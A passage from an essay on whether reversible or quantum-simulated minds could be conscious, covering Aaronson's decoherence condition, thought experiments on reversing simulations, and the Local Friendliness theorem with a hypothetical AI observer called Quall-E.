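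He considers the condition necessary but not sufficient, since stray qubits decohere all the time and nobody has to call them conscious. He also doesn't think the brain is a quantum computer, because he sees no evidence that it processes information in a non-classical way. He rejects the old idea that consciousness causes decoherence, which happens constantly in stars and asteroids with nobody there to see it.

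One commenter objected that almost every large object meets the condition. A laptop gives off heat, and no one could reverse every effect of moving a stapler. Aaronson's answer is what he calls a "clean digital abstraction layer". A system has one if an outsider could, in principle, obtain a large-scale description of it that meets three requirements:

- The outsider can obtain the description without destroying the system.
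- Together with knowledge of the surroundings, the description predicts very accurately what the system will do.
- Any quantum uncertainty appears in the description only as random noise with known statistics.

The voltages in a laptop's transistors provide such a description. Someone who recorded them could build a second laptop that responded identically to everything, and the heat would make no difference. A Geiger counter has such a description too. Its clicks are unpredictable, but their statistics are known, so the radioactive source can be treated as part of the surroundings. In both cases the decoherence is separable from what the system does, so neither satisfies the condition.

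A system without such a layer would be impossible to copy, because its behaviour would depend on quantum details and the no-cloning theorem rules out duplicating an unknown quantum state. An outsider might not even be able to give reliable probabilities for what it would do next. Aaronson considers it an open question whether brains are like this, and says it is far from obvious whether anything is. He would abandon the view if tiny robots could one day scan living brains and predict their owners' behaviour, apart from differences due to known quantum noise.

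The condition is therefore much stricter than requiring a system to produce heat or entropy. It excludes an ordinary supercomputer running a brain simulation, even though the machine dissipates megawatts. It also differs from the 2025 revision of IIT, under which a dyad that makes occasional random errors has positive φ. The same dyad fails Aaronson's test if the errors have known statistics.

A simulated brain on a quantum computer fails the criterion for consciousness because of error correction. The computer can undo the simulation by applying U† only if the simulation has stayed coherent, which over a long calculation requires continual error correction (fault tolerance). The chip decoheres throughout the calculation, but the records that leave it contain no information about the simulated thoughts. An engineer could change this by letting stray fluctuations determine what the simulated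 brain does next and letting the results leave the chip, but the computer could then no longer undo the simulation.

### How much the solved puzzles prove

Aaronson admits that he has no first-principles argument that he finds convincing. He mentions that the felt passage of time might depend on the second law of thermodynamics, but he doesn't rely on this idea. Instead, he lists puzzles about minds and copies that the condition would resolve.

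| Puzzle | What the condition implies |
|---|---|
| A machine on Mars builds a copy of a person from an emailed scan, and the original is killed | The copy has no direct causal link to the original's microscopic state, so the person shouldn't expect to wake up on Mars |
| A computer runs a brain simulation three times and takes a majority vote to catch errors | There are three minds only if the runs are tied to different decoherence events |
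| An enormous lookup table contains a person's response to every possible sequence of stimuli | There is no mind if the table has a clean digital abstraction layer |
| A computer runs the simulation in encrypted form, and the only key is in another galaxy | The scheme may not work, because the amplified fluctuations would not be encrypted |
| A quantum computer runs U and then U†, or queries a Vaidman brain | There is no mind, because fault tolerance keeps the simulation from decohering |

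He also uses it to dismiss Boltzmann brains, hypothetical observers that form by chance in the far future of the universe.

These cases are weaker evidence for the assumption than the list suggests, though it is striking that one assumption applies to so many. Nobody knows the right answers to these puzzles, so nobody can check the assumption against them. It resolves most of them by ruling out a mind in the troublesome system, and any sufficiently strict requirement would do the same. For example, a rule that only living cells can be conscious would rule out minds in the table, the encrypted simulation and the quantum computer.

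Aaronson anticipates this comparison. He insists that a boundary between conscious and unconscious systems must rest on objective facts that could plausibly matter morally. Otherwise people could use the same reasoning to deny that intelligent extraterrestrials, or a minority they disliked, are conscious. His condition meets this requirement better than the rule about cells does, because whether someone can copy or restore a being seems relevant to how one may treat it. This makes the condition worth taking seriously, but it isn't evidence that the condition is true.

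The list also gives less support to irreversibility than to the impossibility of copying, because only the last row is about reversal. The lookup table and the emailed scan are puzzling because people can copy information, and they would be just as puzzling if every computer ran irreversibly.

Aaronson's position also contrasts awkwardly with his criticism of IIT, in which he argued against Tononi from clear cases, such as the unconsciousness of error-correcting codes. A commenter accused him of the fault he had found in Tononi, because he was willing to conclude that humans are unconscious if aliens turned out to be able to copy, predict and rewind them. Aaronson replied that humans as we know them are a clear case of consciousness, but humans whom aliens can rewind are not. This reply is fair, but his own puzzles are not clear cases either, so they cannot support a theory in the way he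 thought clear cases could refute one.

### Killing and hurting what can be restored

The condition seems to have the horrible consequence that it would be permissible to torture or destroy a machine that behaved exactly like a human being and begged for its life, as long as the machine never decohered irreversibly.

Aaronson replies by asking what it would mean to kill such a being. The owner of a classical simulation can restore it from a backup. If the simulation is quantum and some operator K corresponds to killing it, applying K† brings it back. Killing in the ordinary sense is irreversible. He says this reply mattered to him personally because he had long worried that denying consciousness to an odd kind of computer was like denying it to people of another race. Being able to undo whatever had happened to the computer seemed to him a real difference.

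He applies the same reasoning to Schrödinger's cat, which a quantum event supposedly leaves in a superposition of alive and dead. To prove the superposition, an experimenter must make the two alternatives interfere, which requires bringing both to a common state. Suppose one operation brings the live cat to that state and another brings the dead cat there. Performing the second operation and then the inverse of the first turns the dead cat into a live one. Anyone who can do the experiment can therefore revive the cat, so he doubts that it was ever dead in the usual sense.

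The Oxford physicist Andrew Steane (2026), in *The extended Wigner's friend, many- and single-worlds and reasoning from observation*, makes the point with a test whose operator would take a dead cat, |D⟩, to (|A⟩ − |D⟩)/√2, where |A⟩ is a live one. Anyone who then looked would find a live cat half the time. He calculates that testing a 4-kilogram cat in a superposition of two places 10 centimetres apart for one second would require knowing or controlling the local gravitational acceleration to about 10⁻³³ metres per second squared. Steane thinks it is unknown whether this is possible even in principle. The puzzle about undone minds may therefore never arise for animals, but it arises for computers because fault tolerance would protect a simulated cat from disturbances that nobody could keep away from a real one.

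The argument works better for killing than for hurting. Death is bad largely because of the life it takes away, and restoring the victim gives that life back. But pain is bad while it lasts. If a simulated person was in agony for a minute, returning the computer to its earlier state removes the memory and every other effect, but it isn't obvious that this undoes the agony itself. Aaronson can say that there was no agony, but he would then be relying on his condition for consciousness to reach the moral conclusion, so he couldn't also use that conclusion to support the condition.

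A commenter called it cowardly to argue that torture is real only if evidence of it remains. Aaronson answered that his doubts apply only when any remaining trace would contradict the laws of physics, as it would if the suffering took place in one arm of an interference experiment and the arms then recombined. In those cases, he says, nothing should lead us to call what happened suffering rather than a simulation of it. By contrast, in his view, if a supernova destroyed an inhabited planet and no one ever learned of it, photons too faint to detect would still carry traces of what had happened there, and the inhabitants' joys and sufferings would have been real.

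This argument rests on an unusual view. Aaronson thinks one can make a strong case that questions about who is conscious belong with questions about what we ought to value, although they look like questions of fact. If so, it is reasonable to argue from whether something can be undone to whether it is conscious. Another commenter objected that whether he himself was conscious seemed to him a plain question of fact with an obvious answer.

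### Photons, mirrors and a sealed room

In the first comment on the talk, wolfgang described a perfectly unitary computer from which a single photon escapes into space, and objected that it would be absurd if this photon made the computer conscious. Aaronson replied that decoherence is only a necessary condition for consciousness, and that one photon carries away too little information to matter in any plausible version of the view.

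The reply is right about the amount of information, although one photon can do more than it suggests. Steane considers a superposition in which many qubits are all 0 in one alternative and all 1 in the other. Losing a single qubit makes the remaining ones behave as an ordinary mixture. So if the simulated brain is in a superposition of deciding yes and deciding no, and a photon leaves only when it decides yes, the two decisions can no longer interfere, however many qubits they involve. This makes the decision irreversible, but U† can still undo everything else the brain did in each alternative. Some larger number of photons would have to be enough for consciousness, and Aaronson proposes no number. When another commenter suggested treating the condition as a scale instead of a sharp line, Aaronson called it a very fair reaction.

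wolfgang then made the problem harder. Let enough photons leave to satisfy the condition, but put a mirror at the end of their path. A radioactive device chooses with even odds whether the mirror sends them back, which restores unitarity, or lets them go. Is the computer conscious half the time, always, or in a superposition of conscious and unconscious?

Aaronson said instead that if the apparatus could have restored unitarity, that is a clue that no consciousness was there at all, even when the photons escape. Similarly, he thinks a program is not conscious if someone could copy it perfectly, whether or not anyone does.

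This answer changes the condition. The talk requires that the records are in fact lost for good, and he accepts that one might have to look billions of years ahead to be certain. Under the reply about the mirror, it must also have been impossible for anyone to recover them. So when the mirror lets the photons go, the computer may be conscious under the first condition but isn't under the second.

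Both versions have a drawback. Under the first, whether someone is in pain today could depend on what happens to some photons in the distant future. Aaronson thinks this sounds worse than it is. Consciousness presumably plays no causal role in the fundamental laws, so the condition doesn't make the future influence the past. Steane, who defines a permanent record in a similar way, compares it with the horizon of a black hole, whose exact position depends on everything that will ever fall in. Nobody rejects general relativity for that reason. The comparison suits Steane's purpose, which is to say when a quantum measurement has a definite outcome. It is less reassuring when applied to pain, because a person in pain seems to know about it at the time. IIT doesn't have this problem, since φ depends only on a system's present state and its rules.

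The second version avoids waiting but depends on what counts as possible, and for whom. Aaronson accepts that if someone could enclose the Earth and make it a closed unitary system without slicing up our brains, his view would be false, given that we are conscious. (The same worry applies to the universe as a whole, if its evolution is unitary and eventually brings separated branches back together.)

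Some members of his audience proposed that beings who could rewind us should regard us as unconscious, while we should go on regarding one another as conscious. He was happy to accept this. On this view, there is no fact about who is conscious, only facts about who should regard whom as conscious. This deals with the mirror, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a person's pain is real no matter who is watching.

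Luke Somers, another commenter, described a case that doesn't require photons to escape. A quantum computer simulates Alice, who is as good a candidate for consciousness as any simulation could be, together with a sealed room much larger than she is. Alice's thinking is irreversible, as a brain's is. She takes blank bits from the room and returns used ones, as a living body takes in food and gives off heat. If she takes in too many used bits, she dies. Alice and the room together form a reversible system. Later, a quantum coin toss determines whether the room releases its used bits into space or the computer runs everything backwards to the start.

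Up to the toss, the events are the same in both cases. Somers argues that it makes no sense to call Alice conscious in one and unconscious in the other. Aaronson's answer to the mirror case would imply that she is unconscious in both, because the computer could have reversed her. That is consistent, but it means that a being who produces entropy at the same rate and for the same purposes as we do lacks experience because of the walls around her surroundings.

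The brain constantly merges different states into one, as an AND gate does. A reversible computer that simulates the brain has to keep in memory the information that this merging would otherwise erase, and that memory is Alice's sealed room. Any U that simulates an ordinary brain must therefore contain such a room, so the room isn't an exotic addition to the original case.

Somers concludes that consciousness requires an arrow of time only locally. Alice must be able to get rid of entropy into her surroundings, and it doesn't matter whether someone later reverses the whole arrangement. His version keeps what seems most plausible in Aaronson's proposal, the link between experience and the direction in which memories accumulate. It doesn't depend on the far future or on what anyone else could do. But it gives up the conclusion that unitary computation is unconscious, since Alice is conscious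 while U runs, and it offers no verdict on ordinary computers, which get rid of entropy too. I doubt that irreversibility in the stronger sense adds anything

 that a theory of consciousness needs.

A last objection, from a commenter called francis, was that decoherence depends on an arbitrary choice of boundary between a system and its surroundings. Aaronson replied that position has a special role in the laws of physics, because things interact with what is near them, so dividing the world into regions of space is not arbitrary. He conceded that irreversible decoherence in present quantum theory reflects a lack of control over the surroundings, which is why he looks to cosmology for something more fundamental. On a quantum computer, though, nearness in the simulated world need not match nearness on the chip, so Alice and her room can be separate in the simulation while their qubits are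 mixed together in the hardware.

### A simulation that talks about its experiences

Suppose a classical computer simulates someone's brain neuron by neuron. When asked about consciousness, the simulation says that it is conscious and describes what red looks like to it. According to Aaronson, the simulation is probably wrong to say it is conscious. But it makes these remarks for the same reasons as the original person, whose brain has the same pattern of connections. If the simulation is not conscious, then the person's remarks are not due to consciousness either, and nobody's testimony is evidence of it.

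Aaronson first replies that a crude chatbot can also claim to be conscious, and no one thinks this casts doubt on human reports. He argues that a second copy of the brain simulation, running on another computer, would give exactly the same answers to the same questions, which would show that the simulation is an automaton. He expects that people who saw this would come to think of the simulation as no more conscious than a book. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, added that a machine can produce smoke like that of a burning building, but this doesn't show that fire plays no part in producing smoke when a building really burns.

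Neither reply fully answers the objection. The chatbot repeats what its programmer wrote, whereas the simulation produces its remarks through the same steps as a human brain. Porter's smoke machine makes smoke in a different way from a fire, but the simulation copies every step that neuroscience describes and leaves out only the unpredictable microscopic details. If it still talks about experience, those details aren't needed to produce such talk.

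Dan Haffey proposed an experiment. Raise a population of simulated minds from infancy without ever mentioning consciousness to them, and see whether they come up with the subject. Aaronson suggested two groups, one that believes itself to be made of flesh and one that knows how easily it can be copied. He distinguished three outcomes:

1. Neither group takes any interest in consciousness. This would suggest that something about human brains makes a difference to what people say.
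2. Both groups argue about it as humans do. He agreed that this would severely weaken his view, because nothing people say about their experience would have any causal connection with having it.
3. The first group argues as humans do, but the second group's opinions change almost beyond recognition once it has seen the copies.

He thought the third outcome most likely, but it would help his case less than he supposes. It would show that beliefs about being copied influence opinions about consciousness. The first group, which is just as easy to copy, would still have written the same books about experience as humans, without having any experiences.

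The unfolding argument raises a similar problem for IIT. In both cases, the theory makes consciousness depend on a feature that a system can lose without any change in its reports.

### Minds run backwards

Functionalists don't accept the condition. On their view, the simulated brain is conscious while U runs, because it carries out the right computation. Aaronson held this view for seven or eight years. The view doesn't settle what happens while U† runs. That question came up in May 2001 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology.

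Corbin (2001), in *Reversible Computation and Experience*, argued that a conscious computer would be just as conscious while undoing its calculation. Undoing the calculation is exactly what would happen if the direction of time were reversed, and he said there is no standpoint from which anyone could claim that time is going one way rather than the other. He concluded that the reversed experience must be the same experience, so un-experiencing something pleasant would be as pleasant as experiencing it.

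Another member compared this with Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Jim Fehlinger quoted a scene in which a simulated man counts while a computer computes his states in reverse order.

Corbin's conclusion follows from functionalism only with the further premise that the direction of the computer's clock is irrelevant. Functionalists identify a mental state by what typically causes it and what it causes. Injury causes pain, for example, which causes a cry. During U† the cry comes first and the injury last, so by the computer's clock nothing has the causal role of pain. One can support the premise by noting that the states with more memories are the later ones from the brain's own point of view, whichever order the computer reaches them in.

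The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects that premise. In "On the Passing of Time", a chapter of *The Metaphysics Within Physics* (2007), he argues that time has a direction of its own, which doesn't depend on entropy or on us. He considers an exact time-reversed double of a person, whose nerve signals travel backwards along its cells and whose eyes emit light instead of absorbing it. He argues that these processes are so unlike those in a normal brain that we have no right to assume the double has experiences like ours, or any at all. This argument casts doubt on whether the brain is conscious while U† runs, but not on whether it is conscious while U runs. Someone who accepted it could believe that the brain has experiences during the first minute and stops having them during the second.

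Hal Finney (2001), a programmer and cryptographer, made the question more uncomfortable by considering Bennett's "Brownian" computer, which the random motion of molecules pushes backwards almost as often as forwards. A mind on such a machine would have its first thought and its second, then the second backwards, then forwards again. Without any forward push, a random walk needs about a million steps to get a thousand steps ahead. Each step of the computation would then happen, on average, about 500 times in each direction.

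The mind would not notice the backward steps, because each one erases the memory of the step it undoes. At the end, it remembers a single, orderly series of thoughts. Finney concluded that the only evidence we have is that the calculation finished. Asking the mind what a backward step was like would reveal nothing, because it would answer as if the step had never happened.

Eugene Leitl rightly objected that a tendency to wander is a strange way to define reversible computing. Finney later wrote that the Brownian computer was one model among several but worked in principle, which was enough for the puzzle. Robert Bradbury replied that he thought it was a poor model. An ordinary, heat-producing computer could also undo a simulation. In *What we remember of our conscious experience*, Corbin (2001) recalled a case Finney described in 1997, in which a computer simulates part of a brain by guessing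 the signals about to arrive from elsewhere. If the guess is wrong, the computer restores the earlier state and starts again with the right signals. The same question would arise about the thoughts it had discarded.

Such cases work only while the simulated mind doesn't interact with anything outside the simulation. Once a simulated person has said something to a visitor, U† can't restore the starting state unless it also acts on the visitor. Hanson (1992), in *Reversible Agents*, noted that reversible computing suits tasks that take an input, work on it and return an output. A robot has to keep observing its surroundings, acting on them and talking to others, and he asked whether this necessarily produces extra entropy.

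Steane returned to the problem in May 2026. His paper is mainly about Wigner's friend, an observer whom someone else treats as a quantum system, and he proposes to use the word "observation" only for outcomes that nobody can erase. He also considers an experience that a later process reverses completely, and asks who can be said to have had it, since no physical evidence of it would remain. It is debatable to point to the body and answer "that person", because the experience has had no influence on who the person now is. He adds that such reversals might have happened to all of us many times.

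His question is hard partly because it asks about the end of the process. During the minute before the reversal, a real or simulated brain went through a definite sequence of states, and it is natural to call that brain the subject. The lack of evidence afterwards shows that nobody could ever confirm the experience, as Finney also concluded, but showing that the experience never occurred would take a further argument.

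Steane says that all human experience so far has almost certainly involved irreversible processes, but he remains agnostic about whether it must. That caution seems right, because without a reversible human for comparison, we can't tell whether experience requires irreversibility or has merely accompanied it. Aaronson, who is also uncertain, suspects that there is no victim if the harm can be undone, while Steane thinks it would be deeply wrong to try to manipulate a conscious being so as to erase its experience.

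## An observer simulated on a quantum computer

After U† has reversed the simulation of a mind, the mind can't report what it thought, because a record of the thought would have prevented the reversal. In *Quantum theory as a universal physical theory* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch found a partial way around this. He imagined an artificial observer that writes down that it has seen one definite result, without revealing which.

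He was extending a thought experiment that Eugene Wigner published in 1961. In it, Wigner's friend measures a quantum system in a sealed laboratory. According to the usual equations, the friend and the system enter a superposition of the two possible results and stay in it until Wigner opens the door and asks what the friend saw. Wigner called this absurd because it implied that his friend was in "suspended animation" before answering. He concluded that the equations must fail for conscious beings.

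Quantum Frontiers' *I know I am but what are you?* (2025) separates three assumptions in this reasoning: the friend's brain obeys ordinary quantum mechanics, the friend has a definite experience, and a definite experience requires a fully determined quantum state. An entangled brain has no such state of its own, so the three assumptions cannot all be true. Wigner rejected the first, but the third looks weakest. A warm brain is always entangled with its surroundings, so if the third assumption were literally true, nobody would have a definite experience.

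### Deutsch's experiment with three qubits

A small model needs a qubit Q to observe, a memory qubit M, and a third qubit R for the note.

1. Q starts in |+⟩ and the others are blank, so the state is (|0⟩ + |1⟩)|0⟩|0⟩/√2.
2. The observer looks at Q. A CNOT copies Q's value into M, which gives (|00⟩ + |11⟩)|0⟩/√2.
3. The observer sets R to 1, meaning "I know one definite value". The state is now (|00⟩ + |11⟩)|1⟩/√2.
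4. A second CNOT erases the memory and gives (|0⟩ + |1⟩)|0⟩|1⟩/√2. The note is still there.
5. An experimenter tests whether Q is in |+⟩ or |−⟩, and always finds |+⟩.

If the second step had collapsed Q and M into |00⟩ or |11⟩, Q would be in |0⟩ or |1⟩ after the erasure, and the test would give |−⟩ half the time. The test would also give |−⟩ half the time if R held the result itself, because R would still be entangled with Q. The note does not affect the test because it is identical in both alternatives.

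A long run of |+⟩ results would therefore show that the observation caused no lasting collapse. Deutsch went further and argued that there must have been two copies of the observer, who later merged, because the observer remembers having known a single value, yet the interference requires both. He took this to establish Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, in which every outcome occurs in some branch of the universal quantum state. But Salom (2018), in *To the rescue of Copenhagen interpretation*, gives a counterexample to such inferences: the theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, in which nothing collapses either, but hidden variables determine a single outcome.

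The test also doesn't show that anyone experienced anything, since three qubits can pass it. For evidence of experience, Deutsch relied on the observer's note and on the observer being a machine that could think like a human.

Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, argue that the note has no value as testimony. An observer contemplating 0 would be unlikely to write exactly what it would have written while contemplating 1, and even an extra comma in one case would reveal the result and destroy the interference. To prevent this, the observer must commit beforehand to a fixed message at a fixed time, so it might as well press a button to produce the note.

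This is convincing for a note in free prose, but less so for a note left by pressing a button, if the observer's program presses it only when its memory isn't blank. Such a program treats 0 and 1 alike, so the interference survives, yet an observer that had missed the measurement would leave no note. Wiseman and colleagues allow for a similar device that checks the observer from outside, but object that trusting it would require assuming the quantum description that the experiment is supposed to test. Either device would also confirm only that the memory contained a value, which is true of a thermostat's memory too.

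### Local Friendliness

In *A strong no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox* (2020), Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues proved a theorem that turned Wigner's puzzle into an inequality that experiments can test. They built on Bell's theorem, which shows that certain correlations between distant measurements rule out a combination of plausible assumptions about locality and predetermined results. According to *A review and analysis of six extended Wigner's friend arguments* (2023), the new theorem completes an earlier argument by the physicist Časlav Brukner and uses strictly weaker assumptions than his.

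Wiseman and colleagues describe a simple version with one friend, Charlie. Charlie and a distant observer, Bob, each receive one qubit of an entangled pair. Charlie measures his qubit and sees a result c, either +1 or −1. Alice has complete control over Charlie's laboratory and chooses between two procedures, x = 1 and x = 2. If x = 1, she asks Charlie what he saw and adopts his answer as her result a. If x = 2, she applies U† to Charlie and his laboratory, which undoes his measurement, and then measures his qubit in a different way. Bob also chooses between two measurements, y = 1 and y = 2, and gets a result b.

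The theorem rests on two assumptions, which together make up Local Friendliness:

- Absoluteness of Observed Events: an observed result is a single fact, and not merely a fact relative to some observer or world.
- Local Agency: a choice made as in a randomised trial is uncorrelated with relevant events outside its future light cone, the region that a signal from it could reach without exceeding the speed of light.

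The first assumption implies that c exists in every run, including those in which Alice later erases it. The second assumption implies that c does not depend on x or y, that Bob's results do not depend on x, and that Alice's results do not depend on y.

Let E with two subscripts stand for the average of the product ab under the corresponding choices of x and y. The quantity to measure is

S = E₁₁ + E₁₂ + E₂₁ − E₂₂.

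Consider only the runs with a particular c. Let β₁ and β₂ be Bob's average results for his two measurements, and α Alice's average result when x = 2. When x = 1, her result is c, so the first two terms add up to c(β₁ + β₂), which is at most |β₁ + β₂|. Two results with averages α and β₁ must differ in at least a fraction |α − β₁|/2 of the runs, so E₂₁ is at most 1 − |α − β₁|. By the same reasoning, −E₂₂ is at most 1 − |α + β₂|. These two bounds add up to no more than 2 − |β₁ + β₂|, and so

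S ≤ 2.

This holds for both values of c, and therefore for all runs together. The calculation uses no quantum theory.

Quantum theory predicts a larger value. Suppose the pair starts in the Bell state, Charlie measures 0 or 1, and after a reversal Alice tests for |+⟩ or |−⟩. With suitable measurements by Bob, each of the four correlations has size 1/√2 and only the last is negative, so S = 2√2, or about 2.83. If Charlie's observation collapsed the pair, the reversal would not restore the entanglement. The last two correlations would be zero, and S would fall to about 1.41.

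With two choices each, the inequality has the same form as a well-known Bell inequality, but it follows from weaker assumptions because it doesn't require results to be predetermined. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) explains that the difference appears with three choices each, when some correlations violate Bell inequalities but satisfy Local Friendliness. According to *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026), the theorem is as rigorous as Bell's and testable at least in principle.

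### A human-level AI as the friend

Nobody can apply U† to a human being. The original theorem doesn't specify what counts as an observer, so anyone who doesn't want to accept an experiment's result can deny that the friend observed anything. Wiseman and colleagues try to rule out this objection by using Quall-E, a human-level AI running on a quantum computer, as the friend. Their "thoughtful" theorem states that the following six assumptions can't all be true.

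| Assumption | Content | An approach that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Local Agency | As above | Hidden-variable theories such as Bohm's |
| Physical Supervenience | Every thought depends on physical events within a bounded region of space and time | A version of many worlds with a single non-physical mind |
| Ego Absolutism | My communicable thoughts are real without qualification, and not only relative to a world or an observer | Everett's interpretation, among others |
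| Friendliness | If a system displays independent cognitive ability at least equal to mine, the thoughts it communicates are as real as mine | Spontaneous collapse theories |
| Human-Level Artificial Intelligence | A digital computer can run such an intelligence | Penrose's view |
| Universal Quantum Computing | Very large and very fast quantum computers are physically possible | Theories in which consciousness causes collapse |

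Readers are meant to apply the word "my" to themselves. Under Friendliness, Quall-E's thought about its result is as real as the reader's own thoughts, which are absolutely real under Ego Absolutism. Physical Supervenience places the thought inside the computer at a particular time, so Local Agency applies to it. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) calls this conclusion metaphysically analogous to Absoluteness of Observed Events. The value c now stands for Quall-E's thought, and the inequality S ≤ 2 follows as before. If the two technological assumptions also hold, an experiment could violate the inequality.

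People first talk with Quall-E to satisfy themselves that it thinks at a human level. Quall-E then receives a qubit in place of a bit, thinks about its value and sends Alice a message, all in about a second. If x = 1, she reads the message. If x = 2, she returns it unread, and the computer runs backwards for another second, after which she receives the qubit.

Quall-E might object to losing that second, or fear that the reversal would destroy it and create a new individual. Wiseman and colleagues therefore require its consent and would consider letting it withdraw from any run. They also have to trust that it looks at the qubit and thinks about the value before reporting it. To address possible dishonesty, they would repeat the experiment with other participants, as is usual in science.

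### Denying that the computer thinks

The calculation above sorts all the runs by c, including those that Alice reverses. Someone who holds that a unitary computer has no thoughts denies that c exists in the reversed runs. The bound of 2 then can't be derived, so a measured value of 2.83 doesn't contradict anything. This person rejects Friendliness, one of the six assumptions, because in their view Quall-E passes every conversational test without having thoughts as real as a human's.

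It is hard to confine this denial to the reversed runs. Suppose that a thought requires records that are in fact lost for good, as in the first form of Aaronson's decoherence condition. Quall-E would then have a thought when Alice reads the message and none when she reverses the computer, although its processor did the same thing at the time. This gives up Physical Supervenience, since events within a bounded region no longer settle whether a thought occurred. If a thought instead requires that nobody could have recovered the records, Quall-E has no thought in either kind of run, and the assumption that fails is Friendliness. (Aaronson's full condition would exclude Quall-E even during the initial conversation, because it is a digital program that anyone could copy. In that case reversibility isn't what disqualifies it.)

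Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, finds a gap at the same place. He argues that the number of thinking agents might naturally change between phases of the experiment, even in one-world versions of quantum theory. During the conversation, Quall-E's computer contains no large superposition and regularly discards its intermediate results, but during the crucial second it contains a large superposition and does not regularly discard them. The conversation is evidence only about the computer under the earlier conditions, so the theorem needs a further assumption to extend the conclusion to the crucial second.

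Kent also doubts that consciousness can be left out of the argument. Wiseman and colleagues write of "thoughts" because thoughts seem easier to identify and less controversial. But they defend Ego Absolutism by agreeing with Descartes that nothing is more certain to a person than their own thoughts, and Kent argues that such reasons apply only to conscious thought. If he is right, the theorem is still open to disputes about experience. Someone who denies that Quall-E has experiences can accept that it processes information at a human level and still see no reason why there must be a single fact about what it thought.

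The denial is not ad hoc if it follows from a theory proposed for other reasons, as it does in spontaneous collapse theories. Physicists proposed these theories to explain why ordinary objects have definite positions. Random collapses quickly give large objects, including brains, definite states, but in a quantum computer an error-correcting code repairs the collapses as it would any other fault. Quall-E therefore stays in its superposition, and nothing in its state corresponds to one thought instead of the other.

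IIT provides another independent reason, since its supporters deny that any behaviour guarantees experience. That reason has nothing to do with unitarity, and it would no longer apply if engineers built a quantum computer with the right causal structure. Aaronson's condition is also older than the theorem, and he adopted it because of puzzles about copying. By contrast, the only argument for a rule that nothing reversible can think is that it avoids the problem. Wiseman and colleagues included Friendliness to make sceptics reject a stated principle instead of excluding inconvenient friends one at a time, and it succeeds in doing so.

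### Frauchiger and Renner's contradiction

Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner argued in *Quantum theory cannot consistently describe the use of itself* (2018) that observers who apply quantum theory to one another can reach contradictory certainties. Their argument needs no inequality. Aaronson, in *It’s hard to think when someone Hadamards your brain*, presents it as an older paradox of Lucien Hardy's with conscious observers in place of qubits. Charlie and Diane can each think one of two thoughts, 0 or 1, and someone has put them into the joint state

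(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩)/√3.

Alice tests Charlie's whole brain for |+⟩ or |−⟩, and Bob does the same to Diane's. The probability that both find |−⟩ is 1/12. Yet the following reasoning seems to show that it can't happen:

1. If Alice finds |−⟩, Diane must be thinking 1, because if Diane were thinking 0, Charlie would be in |+⟩.
2. If Diane is thinking 1, Charlie must be thinking 0, because the state has no |11⟩ term.
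3. If Charlie is thinking 0, Diane is in |+⟩, so Bob can't find |−⟩.

Aaronson rejects the third step. It would hold if nobody disturbed Charlie, but Alice is about to perform a drastic operation on Charlie's brain, so what would be certain without the operation no longer follows. In his view, each statement is about what a particular measurement would reveal, and one can't chain such statements when the measurements exclude one another. Steane similarly advises allowing for the later erasure of observations.

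This reply doesn't require Charlie and Diane to be unconscious. Aaronson could have appealed to his decoherence condition, since Alice and Bob have complete control over both brains, but Frauchiger and Renner's argument fails even without that appeal. So the paradox is a poor reason to deny experience to unitary systems. The Local Friendliness theorem is harder to answer in this way. *Implications of Local Friendliness violation for quantum causality* (2021) points out that Frauchiger and Renner's argument relies on assumptions specifically about quantum theory, while the derivation of S ≤ 2 does not.

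### Neither experience, or both

Salom offers a different solution to Frauchiger and Renner's paradox, in which the isolated friend perceives neither result. He wants to preserve the Copenhagen interpretation, which he takes to combine unitary evolution between measurements with collapse on measurement. Others had concluded that this combination was inconsistent, because Wigner and his friend would disagree about whether the friend's measurement had caused a collapse. If the friend perceives neither result, no collapse has occurred, and the two do not disagree.

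Salom's argument starts with a friend that is a single photon. Its polarisation becomes vertical or horizontal according to a particle's spin, and the two are then entangled. A test for the entangled state succeeds every time, and no one finds this paradoxical. If someone then measures the photon's polarisation, they find it vertical or horizontal with equal probability, but the result gives no information about the spin before the test. He then adds particles to the friend and asks at what point a paradox is supposed to appear.

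The example shows that if Wigner first tests for the superposition and then asks his friend what the result was, the answer is no evidence about what the friend saw before the test. The step from photons to people proves less. Panpsychists attribute some form of experience even to fundamental particles, and anyone who thinks that a waking person has experience but a photon doesn't must already accept that it begins somewhere between the two, regardless of what happens to superpositions. Salom's friend is also in the condition that Wigner called suspended animation. When the door opens, the friend will claim, from a false memory, to have seen the result some time ago.

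Everettians give the opposite answer, that the friend has both experiences. After the observation, the state is

(|0⟩|friend sees 0⟩ + |1⟩|friend sees 1⟩)/√2.

Unitary evolution acts on each term as if the other were absent. If the program would have an experience when given a plain 0, exactly the same process takes place in the first term. The same holds for 1 in the second term. Each friend sees only one result, not a blur of both, and correctly reports this. Applying U† then recombines the two into a single observer who remembers neither result.

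The three-qubit model is too small to support this account. If we leave out the note, the state after the observation is (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, which equals (|++⟩ + |−−⟩)/√2, so it doesn't determine whether the memory holds 0 and 1 or |+⟩ and |−⟩. A program that copies the value into many places and acts on it gives 0 and 1 a special role, so an Everettian needs something like Quall-E before counting experiences makes sense.

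This answer requires giving up Ego Absolutism. If Quall-E's thoughts are real only relative to a branch, so are Alice's and the reader's. Two other approaches also give up Ego Absolutism in some form. In QBism, which treats quantum states as an agent's personal expectations, an agent's thoughts are real for that agent but not necessarily for others. In Carlo Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, physical events are facts only relative to other systems. All three approaches can let a unitary computer think, and they avoid the contradiction by giving up a single, absolute account of what it thought.

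### From a photon's path to 10¹⁹ logical qubits

Bong and colleagues tested the inequalities with photons in 2020. A photon's polarisation was the observed qubit, and its path was the friend. A polarising beam splitter, which sends different polarisations along different paths, performed the "observation", and the experimenters could reverse it. They found violations, one of them despite roughly 20 per cent noise. A 2019 photon experiment by Proietti and colleagues had already violated such inequalities, though this became clear only after the theorem appeared.

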